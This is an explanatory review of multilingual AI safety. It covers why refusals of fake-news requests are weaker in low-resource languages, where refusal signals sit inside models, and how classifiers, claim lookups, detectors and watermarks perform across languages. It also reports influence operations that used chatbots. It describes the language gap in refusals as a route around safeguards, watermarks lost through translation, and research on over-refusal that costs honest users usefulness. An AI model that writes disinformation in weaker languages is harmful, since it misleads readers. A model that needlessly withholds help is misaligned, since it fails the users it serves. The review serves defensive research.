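
To train a model to refuse, developers give it harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust its parameters until it also declines similar requests it has not seen. If most of the examples are in English, a refusal in Nepali depends on the model processing the Nepali request much as it would an English one. This often works, but better in some languages than in others. Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations.

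### Safety data is mostly English

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) counted 153 safety papers from 2024, 118 of which covered only English. They found about a tenth as much work on Chinese as on English. Of 20 leading models that handle many languages, only 5 came with reports of multilingual safety training and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

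Public datasets are just as lopsided. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a catalogue of open safety datasets, reports that English dominates, and *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of English-only datasets in it at 78.5%. The 2026 paper also reviewed 43 studies of safety beyond English and found that only 7.7% of their datasets included any language with almost no digital text.

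These figures describe published work. AI companies keep most of their training data private, and it may contain a smaller share of English than public datasets do. Model behavior provides some indirect evidence. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that ChatGPT was much safer than a rival model in English but that its lead was smaller in other languages. The paper suggests that OpenAI had done most of its safety work in English. This is plausible, but the version of ChatGPT tested is now more than three years old.

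A shortage of safety examples in neglected languages is not the only reason refusals carry over unevenly. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that safety training in high-resource languages made models safer, but training in lower-resource ones brought minimal improvement. This is probably because refusal training builds on what a model has already learned from ordinary text, so safety examples in Yoruba have little to build on if that text contained little Yoruba.

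### False news is rare in safety data of any language

Models also write many of the false articles that people request in English, so the language of the data can't be the whole explanation. Kaneko and colleagues used GPT-5 to search seven public datasets for safety training or testing. It found 1,397 examples related to fake news, compared with 17,558 related to toxic content and 16,159 related to social bias.

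The paper gives these as 0.33%, 4.20% and 3.87% of 417,787 examples. But the listed sizes of the seven datasets add up to 517,787, so the correct shares are probably 0.27%, 3.4% and 3.1%. Either way, fake news is about a twelfth as common as each of the other two.

Most of the shortage of fake-news examples is in the two largest datasets, hh-rlhf and BeaverTails, which developers can use for training. In AdvBench and JBB, two small sets of harmful requests used for testing, about 7% of the examples concern fake news. A developer who relied on public data could therefore test a model on fake-news requests much more thoroughly than they had trained it to refuse them.

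It is less clear how much the shortage weakens refusals. The models refused requests for abusive or prejudiced content only slightly more often than requests for false news, but we would expect a larger gap if they had trained on twelve times as many examples of such content. Private datasets may contain more false news than public ones, or extra examples may have little effect after a certain point.

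The shortage could widen a gap between languages, though it can't create one by itself because it affects every language. If a dataset has few examples of false news and most are in English, it may have almost none in Turkish or Igbo.

### Recognising a false story

A model that doesn't understand a request can't refuse it for being harmful. The small models that Nawal and colleagues tested could explain what a request was for less than half the time in lower-resource languages. Larger models did so between 60.1% and 94.7% of the time. But a model that can't tell what a user wants will seldom write a usable article, so misunderstanding explains unusable replies better than it explains fluent, false ones.

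A model may also interpret the request correctly but fail to identify the claim as false. Vykopal and colleagues suspected this when models went along with regional rumours more readily than with famous hoaxes. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a model that, in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model needs cultural knowledge from its original training text to detect harmful content in Taiwanese Mandarin, and that translated safety examples are not enough.

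Translation can help separate weak language skills from weak local knowledge. When Kaneko and colleagues translated the local news and instructions into English, broken outputs became much less common for languages such as Korean, Japanese and Latvian, but the harmfulness scores barely changed. One would expect this result if the models lacked local knowledge as well as language skills.

However, the scores cover only articles that the models agreed to write, so refusals could have become more common after translation without affecting the scores. Language clearly affected refusals when Khan and colleagues requested the same articles in several languages.

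Kaneko and colleagues also tested whether models could identify their own false articles. They gave each model the false articles it had generated and the true reports behind them, and asked whether each text contained false information. For the six open-weight models, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model as it processes a text. Because the probe does nothing more than this, it can succeed only if those numbers already hold useful information in an accessible form.

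The paper reports the results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of articles labelled false that are false) and recall (the share of false articles that are labelled false).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 100 false articles and 100 true ones, and a classifier labels 90 as false, 72 of them correctly. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 72% and its F1 is about 76%.

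| Model | F1 when asked directly | F1 of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-70B | 62.0 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 60.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama3-70B | 57.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 56.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 scored between 65 and 68 when asked directly. Random guessing would score 50, but labelling every article false would score 67 if half of them were false. By that standard, even GPT-5's direct answers were of little use. The researchers couldn't probe these models because their internal states are not public.

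Kaneko and colleagues conclude that models distinguish truth from falsehood internally better than their answers show. If so, a developer might be able to train a model to use information it already has. But the comparison favours the probe of the models' internal states, which was trained on 60% of the articles, while the models answered without training on the task. A bigger problem is that the probe may have learned to recognise machine-written text, because models wrote all the false articles and the true ones were published news reports. A fairer test would have the same models write true articles too.

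The paper also gives only one score per model, so it doesn't show whether the probe worked less well in Latvian than in English. We would need to know that to explain a language gap.

### A shared refusal signal

Other researchers have looked for the refusal mechanism inside models. They record a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, for many harmful requests and many harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a direction, and the further a request's internal state lies along it, the more likely the model is to refuse. Moving the state further along this direction produces more refusals, and moving it back produces fewer.

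Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether each language has its own refusal signal in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages. The signals they found in English, German, Chinese and Thai each controlled refusals in the other languages too. A model therefore doesn't seem to learn refusal separately in each language, which would explain why English training carries over at all.

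Even when languages share a refusal mechanism, a harmful request still has to trigger it. Wang and colleagues found that models' internal representations of harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated in other languages than in English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

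Poor separation can't be the only cause, though. Yoruba's separation score was 0.32, better than German's, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

Yoruba was also the only language in that study with very little available text and few language tools. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the work on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, and added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia.

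| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette score | Compliance with the English refusal signal added |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian, behaved much like English. Adding the English signal nearly eliminated harmful replies in Belarusian, but in Bashkir and Tajik it only halved them. The signals that Ivanova extracted from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect, even on requests in those languages. The shared mechanism therefore seems to be weaker in languages the model knows less well.

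The compliance rates for Bashkir and Tajik may be too high, because Ivanova counted every reply that was not a refusal as compliance. A garbled answer in Bashkir would count as a harmful one. Ivanova also checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which are related to the three languages or have influenced them, so some translation errors may remain.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that models represent harmfulness in low-resource languages but often fail to act on it by refusing. They tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. But in most languages, a signal learned from high-resource languages still ranked a random harmful request above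 a random harmless one more than 85% of the time.

The models could thus usually tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the harmful ones scored lower in low-resource languages. As an invented example of how this weakens refusals, suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In Swahili, harmful requests score about 4 and harmless ones about 1. The two groups are still easy to tell apart in Swahili, but the model answers both because neither reaches 5. A real model has no such sharp cutoff, and Aziz and colleagues found that the models still answered some requests when the researchers strengthened the signal.

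*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a model that works in English and several Indian languages. A simple classifier could identify a request's language 99.6% of the time from the model's earliest processing, but only 40% of the time from a point partway through. At that point, the model also distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, in much the same way for every language. The refusal forms later and along a nearly unrelated direction. A model can therefore detect harm about equally well in two languages and still refuse more often in one of them.

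These experiments mostly concern other kinds of harm. Some of the harmful requests that Wang, Ivanova and Aziz used came from AdvBench, and Kaneko counted only 35 examples related to fake news among its 520. A request for a false article often looks like an ordinary writing task, so it may produce only a weak signal even in English. If so, changing the language would matter most for requests that a model only just refuses in English, and not at all for those it already accepts. This would fit the modest gaps between languages in models such as GPT-4o, which already wrote most of the false articles requested in English. However, nobody appears to have measured the signal for false news.

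### Languages that nobody planned for

Models can write in many languages simply because their training text from the web happened to include them. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) calls this "incidental multilingualism". A developer may never have tested the model's safety in such a language, or even decided to offer that language.

Models are a poor guide to which languages they support. Mukherjee and colleagues asked five of them for a list, wording the question in 20 ways. Across all the answers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each listed 187 languages, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite listed 18. Llama 4 Maverick listed between 1 and 183, depending on the wording. The researchers also asked for a sentence in each language and checked it with language-identification software. English was the only language that Llama both listed and wrote correctly every time.

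The models rarely declined to work in a language they handled badly. In four kinds of task, including story writing and translation, across about 200 languages, they usually attempted more than 94% of the requests, often with poor results. A model may therefore be able to write false news in many languages in which no one has checked whether it refuses.

Mukherjee and colleagues write that no major provider publishes a list of supported languages. But Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, note that Thai is the only one of the five non-English languages they tested that Llama 3.3 officially supports. Safety training gave that model slightly more protection in Thai than in English, which suggests that deliberate work on a language helps.

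Figures from Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. Llama 3.1, an earlier model in the same series, complied with 10% of harmful requests in Thai but 25% in Japanese, although Japanese has more text online. Qwen and Gemma each complied at nearly the same rate in both languages. If Meta had also worked on Thai for Llama 3.1, that could explain the difference. But Thai is only one language, and Llama complied with 3.8% of requests in Russian, so other factors must matter too.

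### Training methods and their costs

Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed 43 studies, only 11 of which proposed any remedy. One option is to train a separate model for each language. The reviewers found that small models tuned for one language were often safer in it than much larger multilingual ones. But a developer can't easily do this for a hundred languages, so most of the newer methods try to extend what a model has learned in English to other languages.

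*MPO* (2025) uses the reward gap, a measure of how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. This gap is much smaller in lower-resource languages, so the method trains the model to bring the gap in other languages closer to the one in its strongest language. Lemofouet and colleagues report that it consistently beat standard training methods on multilingual safety tests.

*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) works on a smaller part of the model. It identifies the neurons, or individual computing units, that contribute to refusals in English and checks which of them also do so in other languages. It then trains only the neurons involved in English refusals, using matched requests in several languages, so that requests in weaker languages activate more of them. Another method in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues trains a model to represent the same request similarly in every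 language, which avoids having to write example replies in each one.

More data does not always help. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 carefully filtered translated examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another study, researchers trained open-weight models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, this raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 percentage points, because the models also learned from replies that were not clear refusals. Removing those replies made the increase smaller.

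Teaching a model a new language can also weaken its safeguards, even when the training text is harmless. For example, adapting an open-weight model to Hausa may improve its Hausa but make it refuse less often. The group adapting it would need to repeat the safety tests afterwards, but few such tests exist for African languages.

Aziz and colleagues tried to repair refusals without retraining the model. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal states in high-resource languages, then adjusted its cutoff with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. If the classifier flags a request as harmful, the system strengthens the signal that leads to refusal. Otherwise, it suppresses that signal.

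They scored each method by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. In six low-resource languages, their method scored 54.5, compared with 33.6 and 6.8 for two earlier methods. The unmodified models refused 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.8% of harmless ones, a score of about 34, so neither earlier method improved on them. The new method needs few enough resources to be used in many languages, but it requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer could apply it to a closed model.

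Safety training can also make a model less helpful to honest users, and Yoon and colleagues found that this loss of helpfulness is larger in most other languages than in English. They gave harmless requests that sound risky to four open-weight models and to copies that had lost most of their refusals, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. They measured the loss in each language as the share of requests for which GPT-5-mini preferred the copy's answer.

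In many cases, safety training protected users less in other languages than in English and also reduced the models' usefulness more. In Chinese, it protected users about as well as in English but usually still reduced usefulness more. Refusals accounted for most of the loss in usefulness on the hardest set of requests. On the other two sets, the models usually answered, but with less practical detail and narrower coverage.

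Qwen3 seemed to lose little usefulness in some languages, but only because its safeguards often failed to activate there. A developer who looked only at complaints about unnecessary refusals could mistake this for good training. GPT-5-mini's judgements may be less reliable outside English, and none of these results is specific to false news. Still, a newsroom working in Korean or Arabic could plausibly get thinner drafts on sensitive subjects than one working in English, even if the model never refused.

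## What protection is left when a model does not refuse?

When a model does not refuse to write a false article, other safeguards may still stop or expose it. The company running the model can screen the request, or look up the claim before the model starts writing. After publication, detection software or a hidden mark in the text may reveal that a model wrote the article. Most of these tools work better in some languages than in others, but not always in the same languages as refusals do.

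### Screening the request

A safety classifier is a separate model that labels requests or replies as safe or unsafe so that the system can block the unsafe ones. Meta's Llama Guard classifiers compare each request with a fixed list of harm categories. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy along with the request and determines whether the request breaks it.

Khan and colleagues ran three generations of Llama Guard on the 669,280 requests from their template experiment. They also tested ShieldGemma. Nearly all the claims in the requests were false, so an ideal classifier would have flagged nearly every request. The table shows the share that each classifier flagged.

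| Language | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.2% | 6.1% | 42.6% | 6% |
| Arabic | 5.5% | 5.0% | 46.7% | 4% |
| French | 1.5% | 8.3% | 37.8% | 4% |
| Turkish | 0.2% | 7.6% | 33.8% | 5% |
| Urdu | 0.7% | 10.2% | 50.3% | 3% |
| Farsi | 0.2% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 5% |
| Nepali | 0.2% | 4.0% | 42.2% | 2% |
| Igbo | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.1% | 0% |

Khan and colleagues attribute the jump in the third generation mainly to a new category for defamation. That can't be the whole explanation if defamation means false claims about a particular person. At most 93 of the 440 templates (21%) have a blank for a political or public figure, but Llama Guard 3 flagged twice that share in English. It probably also flagged many claims about countries and religious groups, but the paper doesn't break the results down by category.

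Many false claims fit none of the categories, because the categories describe harmful subjects and a false article can have the same subject as a true one. One request in the dataset asks for an article about how full-time jobs declined throughout Joe Biden's presidency. That claim is about the economy, and it doesn't defame anyone or concern voting. False claims about public health or government policy often fit no category either.

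Adding a category for falsehood would not solve this. Khan and colleagues gave ShieldGemma a policy that banned demonstrably false claims and conspiracy theories, and it still flagged no more than 6% of the requests in any language. It could assess the claims only from its training data, which probably ended before the claims behind the templates spread in 2025.

The paper concludes that classifiers work much less well outside high-resource languages. The Igbo result fits that conclusion, but Llama Guard 3 flagged about as many requests in Nepali as in English, and more in Urdu and Arabic. Khan and colleagues don't report how often the classifier flagged requests for true articles, so its 50% rate in Urdu could mean either that it detects disinformation requests better in that language or that it flags requests indiscriminately.

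Newer classifiers are designed to close the language gap. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) measures missed harm and needless blocking separately for each language. It argues that classifiers often fail outside English because their training never tested the line between safe and unsafe content in other languages. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains on only 13 high-resource languages from those groups, in the hope that the training carries over to the rest. Both rely on general safety data, which has few examples of false news, so their training data may have few as well.

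A classifier that misses many requests can still help if it catches some that the model would have accepted. Human labelling showed that Llama-3.3-70B complied with 80% of requests in English and 94% in Igbo. If Llama Guard 3 had first blocked a random 42.6% of the English requests and 9.1% of the Igbo ones, about 46% and 85%, respectively, would still have produced articles. The English estimate is probably too low, because Llama already refuses many English requests about named people, and the classifier's defamation category would catch some of the same ones.

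### Looking the claim up

A system can also check a claim against the web before writing about it. In the system Khan and colleagues built, Llama first turns the request into a short search query. A search service returns five documents, none from outlets on a list of unreliable sources. Llama then labels the claim factual or non-factual and writes the article only if the label is "factual".

They tested the system on their 440 false claims and on 400 true ones from the same fact-checkers, in all eight languages. It cut the number of false articles by up to 53% but also blocked many true ones. Without the check, Llama had written nearly all of the true articles. The instructions allowed only two labels, neither of them for unclear evidence, so Llama tended to label a claim non-factual when the search found little.

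The check was most accurate for claims about the United States, especially when the search was in English, Arabic or French. For claims about Arab countries, Iran, Nepal and Pakistan, it generally worked best in the local language. It did worse when the language had no connection to the place, as with Turkish searches about Cameroon, and accuracy in Igbo was low throughout. A company using such a system should therefore choose the search language based on where the story is set. If a user asks in English for an article about Nepal, the system should search in Nepali too.

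The test was easier than real use in one respect. Fact-checkers had already debunked every false claim, so the answer was often online. No one has yet debunked a newly invented story. The system might still block it for lack of support, but it would also block an accurate report of something that happened an hour ago.

Khan and colleagues suggest letting models write news articles only when reliable sources confirm the claim, with an exception for verified journalists. This would stop many invented stories, but AI companies would have to decide who counts as a journalist in every country they serve, and a local blogger with a scoop would probably not qualify.

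### Recognising a false article

Once an article is online, software can try to determine whether it is false or whether a machine wrote it. Answering one question does not answer the other, because a newsroom may use a model to translate a true report and a person may write a lie without one.

*BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for both in 78 languages, 58 of them low-resource. Of its roughly 201,000 samples, 61% come from fact-checking organisations and the rest from 19 language models. It trained several small multilingual models as detectors, either on all the languages together or without examples from the target languages. The scores below are F1 scores, where 100 is perfect.

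| Task and detector | No training in target languages: high-resource | No training in target languages: low-resource | Trained on all languages: high-resource | Trained on all languages: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false, average of ten detectors | 81.9 | 72.0 | 84.7 | 81.0 |
| True or false, LaBSE | 96.8 | 94.9 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| Human or machine, LaBSE | 82.4 | 78.5 | 88.7 | 93.2 |
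| Eight classes of truth and authorship, XLM-100 | 53.5 | 28.2 | 48.4 | 50.6 |

According to the paper's summary, detectors lose up to 25.3 points in low-resource languages. That figure comes from an older model tested on the hardest task without training in the target languages. When trained in all of them, the same model did slightly better in low-resource languages than in the others, so the gap seems to come mostly from missing training examples. Where those examples can't be collected, examples from a similar language help. Detectors averaged 68.8 when the training and target languages shared a script, and 52.4 when they didn't.

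LaBSE's scores of 95 or more did not carry over to other data. When Lucas and colleagues tested their detectors on 28 other collections of true and false texts, the best one scored 67.3 and LaBSE scored 47.5. The detectors had probably learned patterns specific to particular sources and models as well as any real signs of falsehood. In many cases there may be no reliable signs to learn, because the wording of an article can't show whether, for example, a polling station has moved.

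The authorship labels may also be wrong for some of the "human-written" text, because Lucas and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to generate articles and posts from the fact-checkers' material and to translate it.

### Better writing is harder to detect

Macko ran three detectors on the social media posts that 16 open-weight models had written in ten languages. On average, the detectors recognised 77% of the posts as machine-written. The rate was 75% in English, and in the other languages it ranged from 72% in Ukrainian to 82% in Hungarian.

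How often the detectors caught a post depended much more on which model wrote it than on its language. They caught 96% of posts by the smallest Qwen3 but only 56% of those by the larger Gemma 3, which wrote the best prose in the study. Of that Gemma model's posts, they caught 79% of the Estonian ones and 37% of the English ones. In this case, detectors gave English speakers less protection than Estonian speakers, although English speakers often benefit from stronger refusals.

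Posts that suited their platform well were also harder to detect. After removing refusals and broken text, Macko found that detection fell from 93% for posts not tailored to a platform to 67% for the best-tailored ones. Tailoring posts to an audience, such as European conservatives, had a smaller effect, lowering detection from 80% to 72%.

Tailoring may not be what makes these posts harder to detect. The best-tailored posts came disproportionately from the Gemma 3 models, whose writing is hard to detect anyway. The detectors also did worst on posts for X, where the length limit leaves less text to analyze.

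### Why false alarms matter

Machines wrote every post in Macko's study, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. On a real platform, detectors also flag honest people. How often they are right depends on how rare machine-written false news is:

share of flags that are correct = (*b* × *t*) / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the share of articles that are machine-written false news, *t* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of all other articles that it flags by mistake.

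If people post a million articles in a week and 1% are machine-written false news, a detector that catches 77% of these finds 7,700. If it also flags 5% of the other 990,000 articles, it raises 49,500 false alarms, and only 13% of its flags are correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raises 9,900 false alarms, and 44% of its flags are correct.

At either rate, deleting every flagged article would remove more legitimate articles than false ones. The platform could instead send flagged articles to human reviewers, but they would need to read the language. The false-alarm rate can also differ between languages, so a platform that applies the same cutoff everywhere might get the better result in English and the worse one in Nepali without knowing it.

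### Watermarks and labels

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model adds while writing. In one common method, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" at each step, and the model slightly favours green words. Readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can count the green words and calculate how far the count exceeds chance:

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

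Here *g* is the number of green words and *n* is the total. A 200-word text without the watermark should have about 100 green words. If it has 130, *z* is 4.2, which would happen by chance in far fewer than one in 10,000 texts. The calculation assumes that each word is an independent draw, which isn't true of real writing, so a careful tester sets the cutoff using real text without a watermark.

Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, tested watermark detection for six methods in 11 languages, allowing a 1% false-alarm rate. On models without instruction tuning, four of the methods detected more than 93% of watermarked texts on average. On the instruction-tuned versions, which are closer to what people use, average detection fell below 70% in 16 of 18 combinations of method and model.

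Google's SynthID-Text performed best. On instruction-tuned models, it detected 94% of texts from Qwen, 91% from Mistral and 60% from Gemma. In the language with the lowest detection rate for each model, the figures were 79%, 78% and 42%.

The cause of the drop is unclear. Nemecek and colleagues say that the next word is less predictable in instruction-tuned text. But they explain that a watermark needs a choice of words, so less predictable text ought to help. The two kinds of model also received different prompts, which could account for part of the drop.

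Detection depended heavily on the choice of cutoff. In one combination, a shared cutoff for all languages caught none of the watermarked texts, while a separate cutoff for each language caught 80%. No language was consistently the worst. None of the 11 was a low-resource language, so the audit doesn't show how well watermarks work in languages such as Igbo or Nepali.

Watermarks can also reduce text quality more in other languages than in English. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) added watermarks by having a model rephrase existing text. In Spanish, French and Russian, an equally detectable watermark changed the meaning more than it did in English, although the tool that measured meaning may work better in English.

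Translation is a bigger problem because it replaces the words that carry the pattern. Mohamed and Gubri (2025), in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, translated watermarked English text into 17 languages. They used watermarking methods designed to survive translation by treating words with the same meaning, such as "house" and "maison", alike. At a 1% false alarm rate, the better of two such methods caught 31% of translations into high-resource languages and 22% of translations into languages they classed as low-resource. These methods need whole words, but models split most words in smaller languages into fragments.

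Mohamed and Gubri recovered much of the signal by translating a suspect text back into up to 20 languages, chosen from 133, and looking for the strongest watermark. On average, this raised the detection rate by 37 percentage points. The method may be practical for an investigator examining one website, but it would be expensive for a platform checking every post.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can generate text without a watermark, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

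Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also label it. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June, explains how to meet these requirements and has separate provisions for text that has had human review and editorial oversight.

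These rules should make honest use of AI easier to recognise, but a covert operation has an obvious reason not to label its articles. The experiment on policy messages also suggests that a label may not make the text less persuasive, even when readers see it.

### Watching accounts and platforms

A company that runs a model can see everything an account asks for, so it can look for suspicious patterns across many requests. Williams and colleagues favour this approach, which avoids having to decide whether each claim is true. But it doesn't work for open-weight models that people run themselves, and no public test appears to show whether it works equally well in every language.

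The last chance to catch a false article is usually on the platform where it spreads. Erdocia and Walsh (2026), in *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective*, report that one large video platform has more than 15,000 moderators for English, fewer than ten for some official EU languages and none for Irish. They also cite leaked documents according to which another platform spent 87% of its misinformation-classification budget on English-language content. They got both figures second-hand, through a series of webinars, and platforms rarely publish the numbers by language needed to check them.

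The Pravda network, a group of sites that republish Russian state media, has an Irish-language site. Fact-checkers found it through informal contacts with colleagues, because nobody was systematically monitoring news in Irish. The site may have done little harm, since virtually all Irish speakers can also read other news in English.

Ireland's Polish speakers may be more exposed. Erdocia and Walsh describe a project in which The Journal, an Irish news outlet, found that many first-generation Polish residents knew little about Irish news or fact-checking. The outlet translated explanatory articles into Polish and distributed them through Polish Saturday schools, and teenagers took them home to their parents. This work stopped when the project ended because there was no funding to continue.

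## Do propaganda operations use these models, and do refusals hinder them?

Propaganda operations linked to Russia and China use language models, mostly to translate, rewrite and comment on material rather than to invent false stories. The models refuse some of these requests, but in the best-documented case the campaign went ahead. Most publicly described operations reached few people, and researchers disagree about whether cheaper text generation will change that.

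### How much disinformation is machine-written

*Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the text in existing disinformation collections was machine-generated. Its main source was MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of social media posts that repeat claims checked by professional fact-checkers. MultiClaim has about 25,000 posts for each year from 2021 to 2023, and the study's data end in March 2024.

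No record exists of who or what wrote these posts, so the researchers used two detectors they had trained on different sets of human and machine text. They counted a post as machine-written only if one detector gave that a probability of 100% and the other gave it a probability above zero. By this measure, the machine-written share rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023 and 2.15% in early 2024. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

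These shares are small enough for detector errors to matter. On five test sets with known authorship, the method flagged 0.25% to 5.8% of human texts as machine-written and caught 50% to 99% of machine texts. In the worst case, about 93% of the flagged texts were machine-written, and Macko and colleagues conclude from this that machines wrote or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts. But machines had written at least half of the texts in every test set, and machine text is much rarer among real posts, so the 93% does not apply to them.

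A rough correction is possible:

share machine-written = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If everything flagged in 2021 was a false alarm, and the method catches half of all machine-written posts, as it did on the social media test set, then the estimated share of machine-written posts in 2023 is (1.85 − 0.93) / (50 − 0.93), or 1.9%. This is close to the researchers' figure, but only because the machine-written posts the method missed roughly cancel out the false alarms. About half of the posts flagged in 2023 would be human work. The correction also assumes that the false-alarm rate stayed the same, and on two of the test sets that rate was more than double the share of posts flagged in 2023.

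Differences between languages are harder to interpret. Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%) had the highest shares among languages with at least 1,000 posts. In a separate collection of Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, the method flagged over 10% of the French posts, about 4.7% of the English ones and under 0.5% of those in Hebrew, Hindi and Arabic. People writing in French may use models more, or the detectors may be prone to false positives in French. One detector was so unreliable in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian that the researchers ignored its positive results in those languages.

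A detector also can't show whether a model invented a claim or only translated it. In a collection of English news articles about US elections, the method flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones. Macko and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that models are used significantly more for disinformation than for legitimate writing. Their figures are too old to show how much disinformation is machine-written in 2026.

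### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a model

Wack and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles that DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site posing as an American news outlet, published between April and November 2023. After the site began using an OpenAI model on September 20, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. The comparison leaves out the two months before the switch, when the site published less, because including them would have exaggerated the increase. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, so the model may not account for the whole increase.

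The site's sources changed too. Before it used a model, it copied most of its articles from outlets that already had the slant it wanted, mainly The Gateway Pundit, an American site, and the Russian state outlet RT. With a model, it could rewrite Fox News stories in a more cynical tone and translate Russian state media into English. Notes that the model left in some published articles show that the operators told it which political slant to take. They also had a model score stories for importance, presumably to choose which ones to publish.

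Wack and colleagues measured topic diversity using entropy, which rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is an increase of 55%, less than the near doubling they report. They calculated entropy separately for each article and then averaged the results, so it shows how many topics a typical article mixed, not how many the site covered.

Most of this output probably served to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper, so that readers would trust the dozen or more invented stories that the operators planted there. The most successful of these claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, as did members of the US Congress. The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of how many falsehoods people encountered. Refusals did not get in the way because a request to rewrite a Fox News story is an ordinary editing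 job.

### What operators ask for

AI companies publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to run more than a hundred social media bot accounts for paying clients. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations as one of seven areas of harm. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that the cases it shares "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable examples. Such reports are good evidence of how operations work, but not of how common they are. The companies also choose which of their successes and failures to publish.

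OpenAI gives the most detail on languages and reach. The table covers five operations from three of its reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The table uses OpenAI's nicknames for all of them except the Burke Institute.

| Operation | Languages written | Main use of ChatGPT | Reported refusal | Reach |
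|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone, for a Russian alleged cult leader held in Argentina | Argentinian Spanish | Translating articles, writing comments and short news items | None | Under ten reactions to a typical Facebook post, but some articles on regional news sites |
| No Bell, from Russia, aimed at Africa | English | Writing commentary and posts | None | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page, but articles on African news sites |
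| Fish Food, linked to the Russian network Rybar | Mainly Russian, English, Spanish | Translating and writing posts | None | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts in one batch |
| Burke Institute, run from Russia | English, German | Promoting articles on a website | None | Few views per post, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for typical Telegram channels |
| Data Center Bandwagon, from China | English, Chinese | Writing comments, making images | Personal attacks on a dissident | Little or none |

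In most of these cases, the deception was not in the text that ChatGPT wrote. The International Burke Institute, for example, presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. ChatGPT didn't write any of the articles, only posts recommending them, which an honest think tank might also request.

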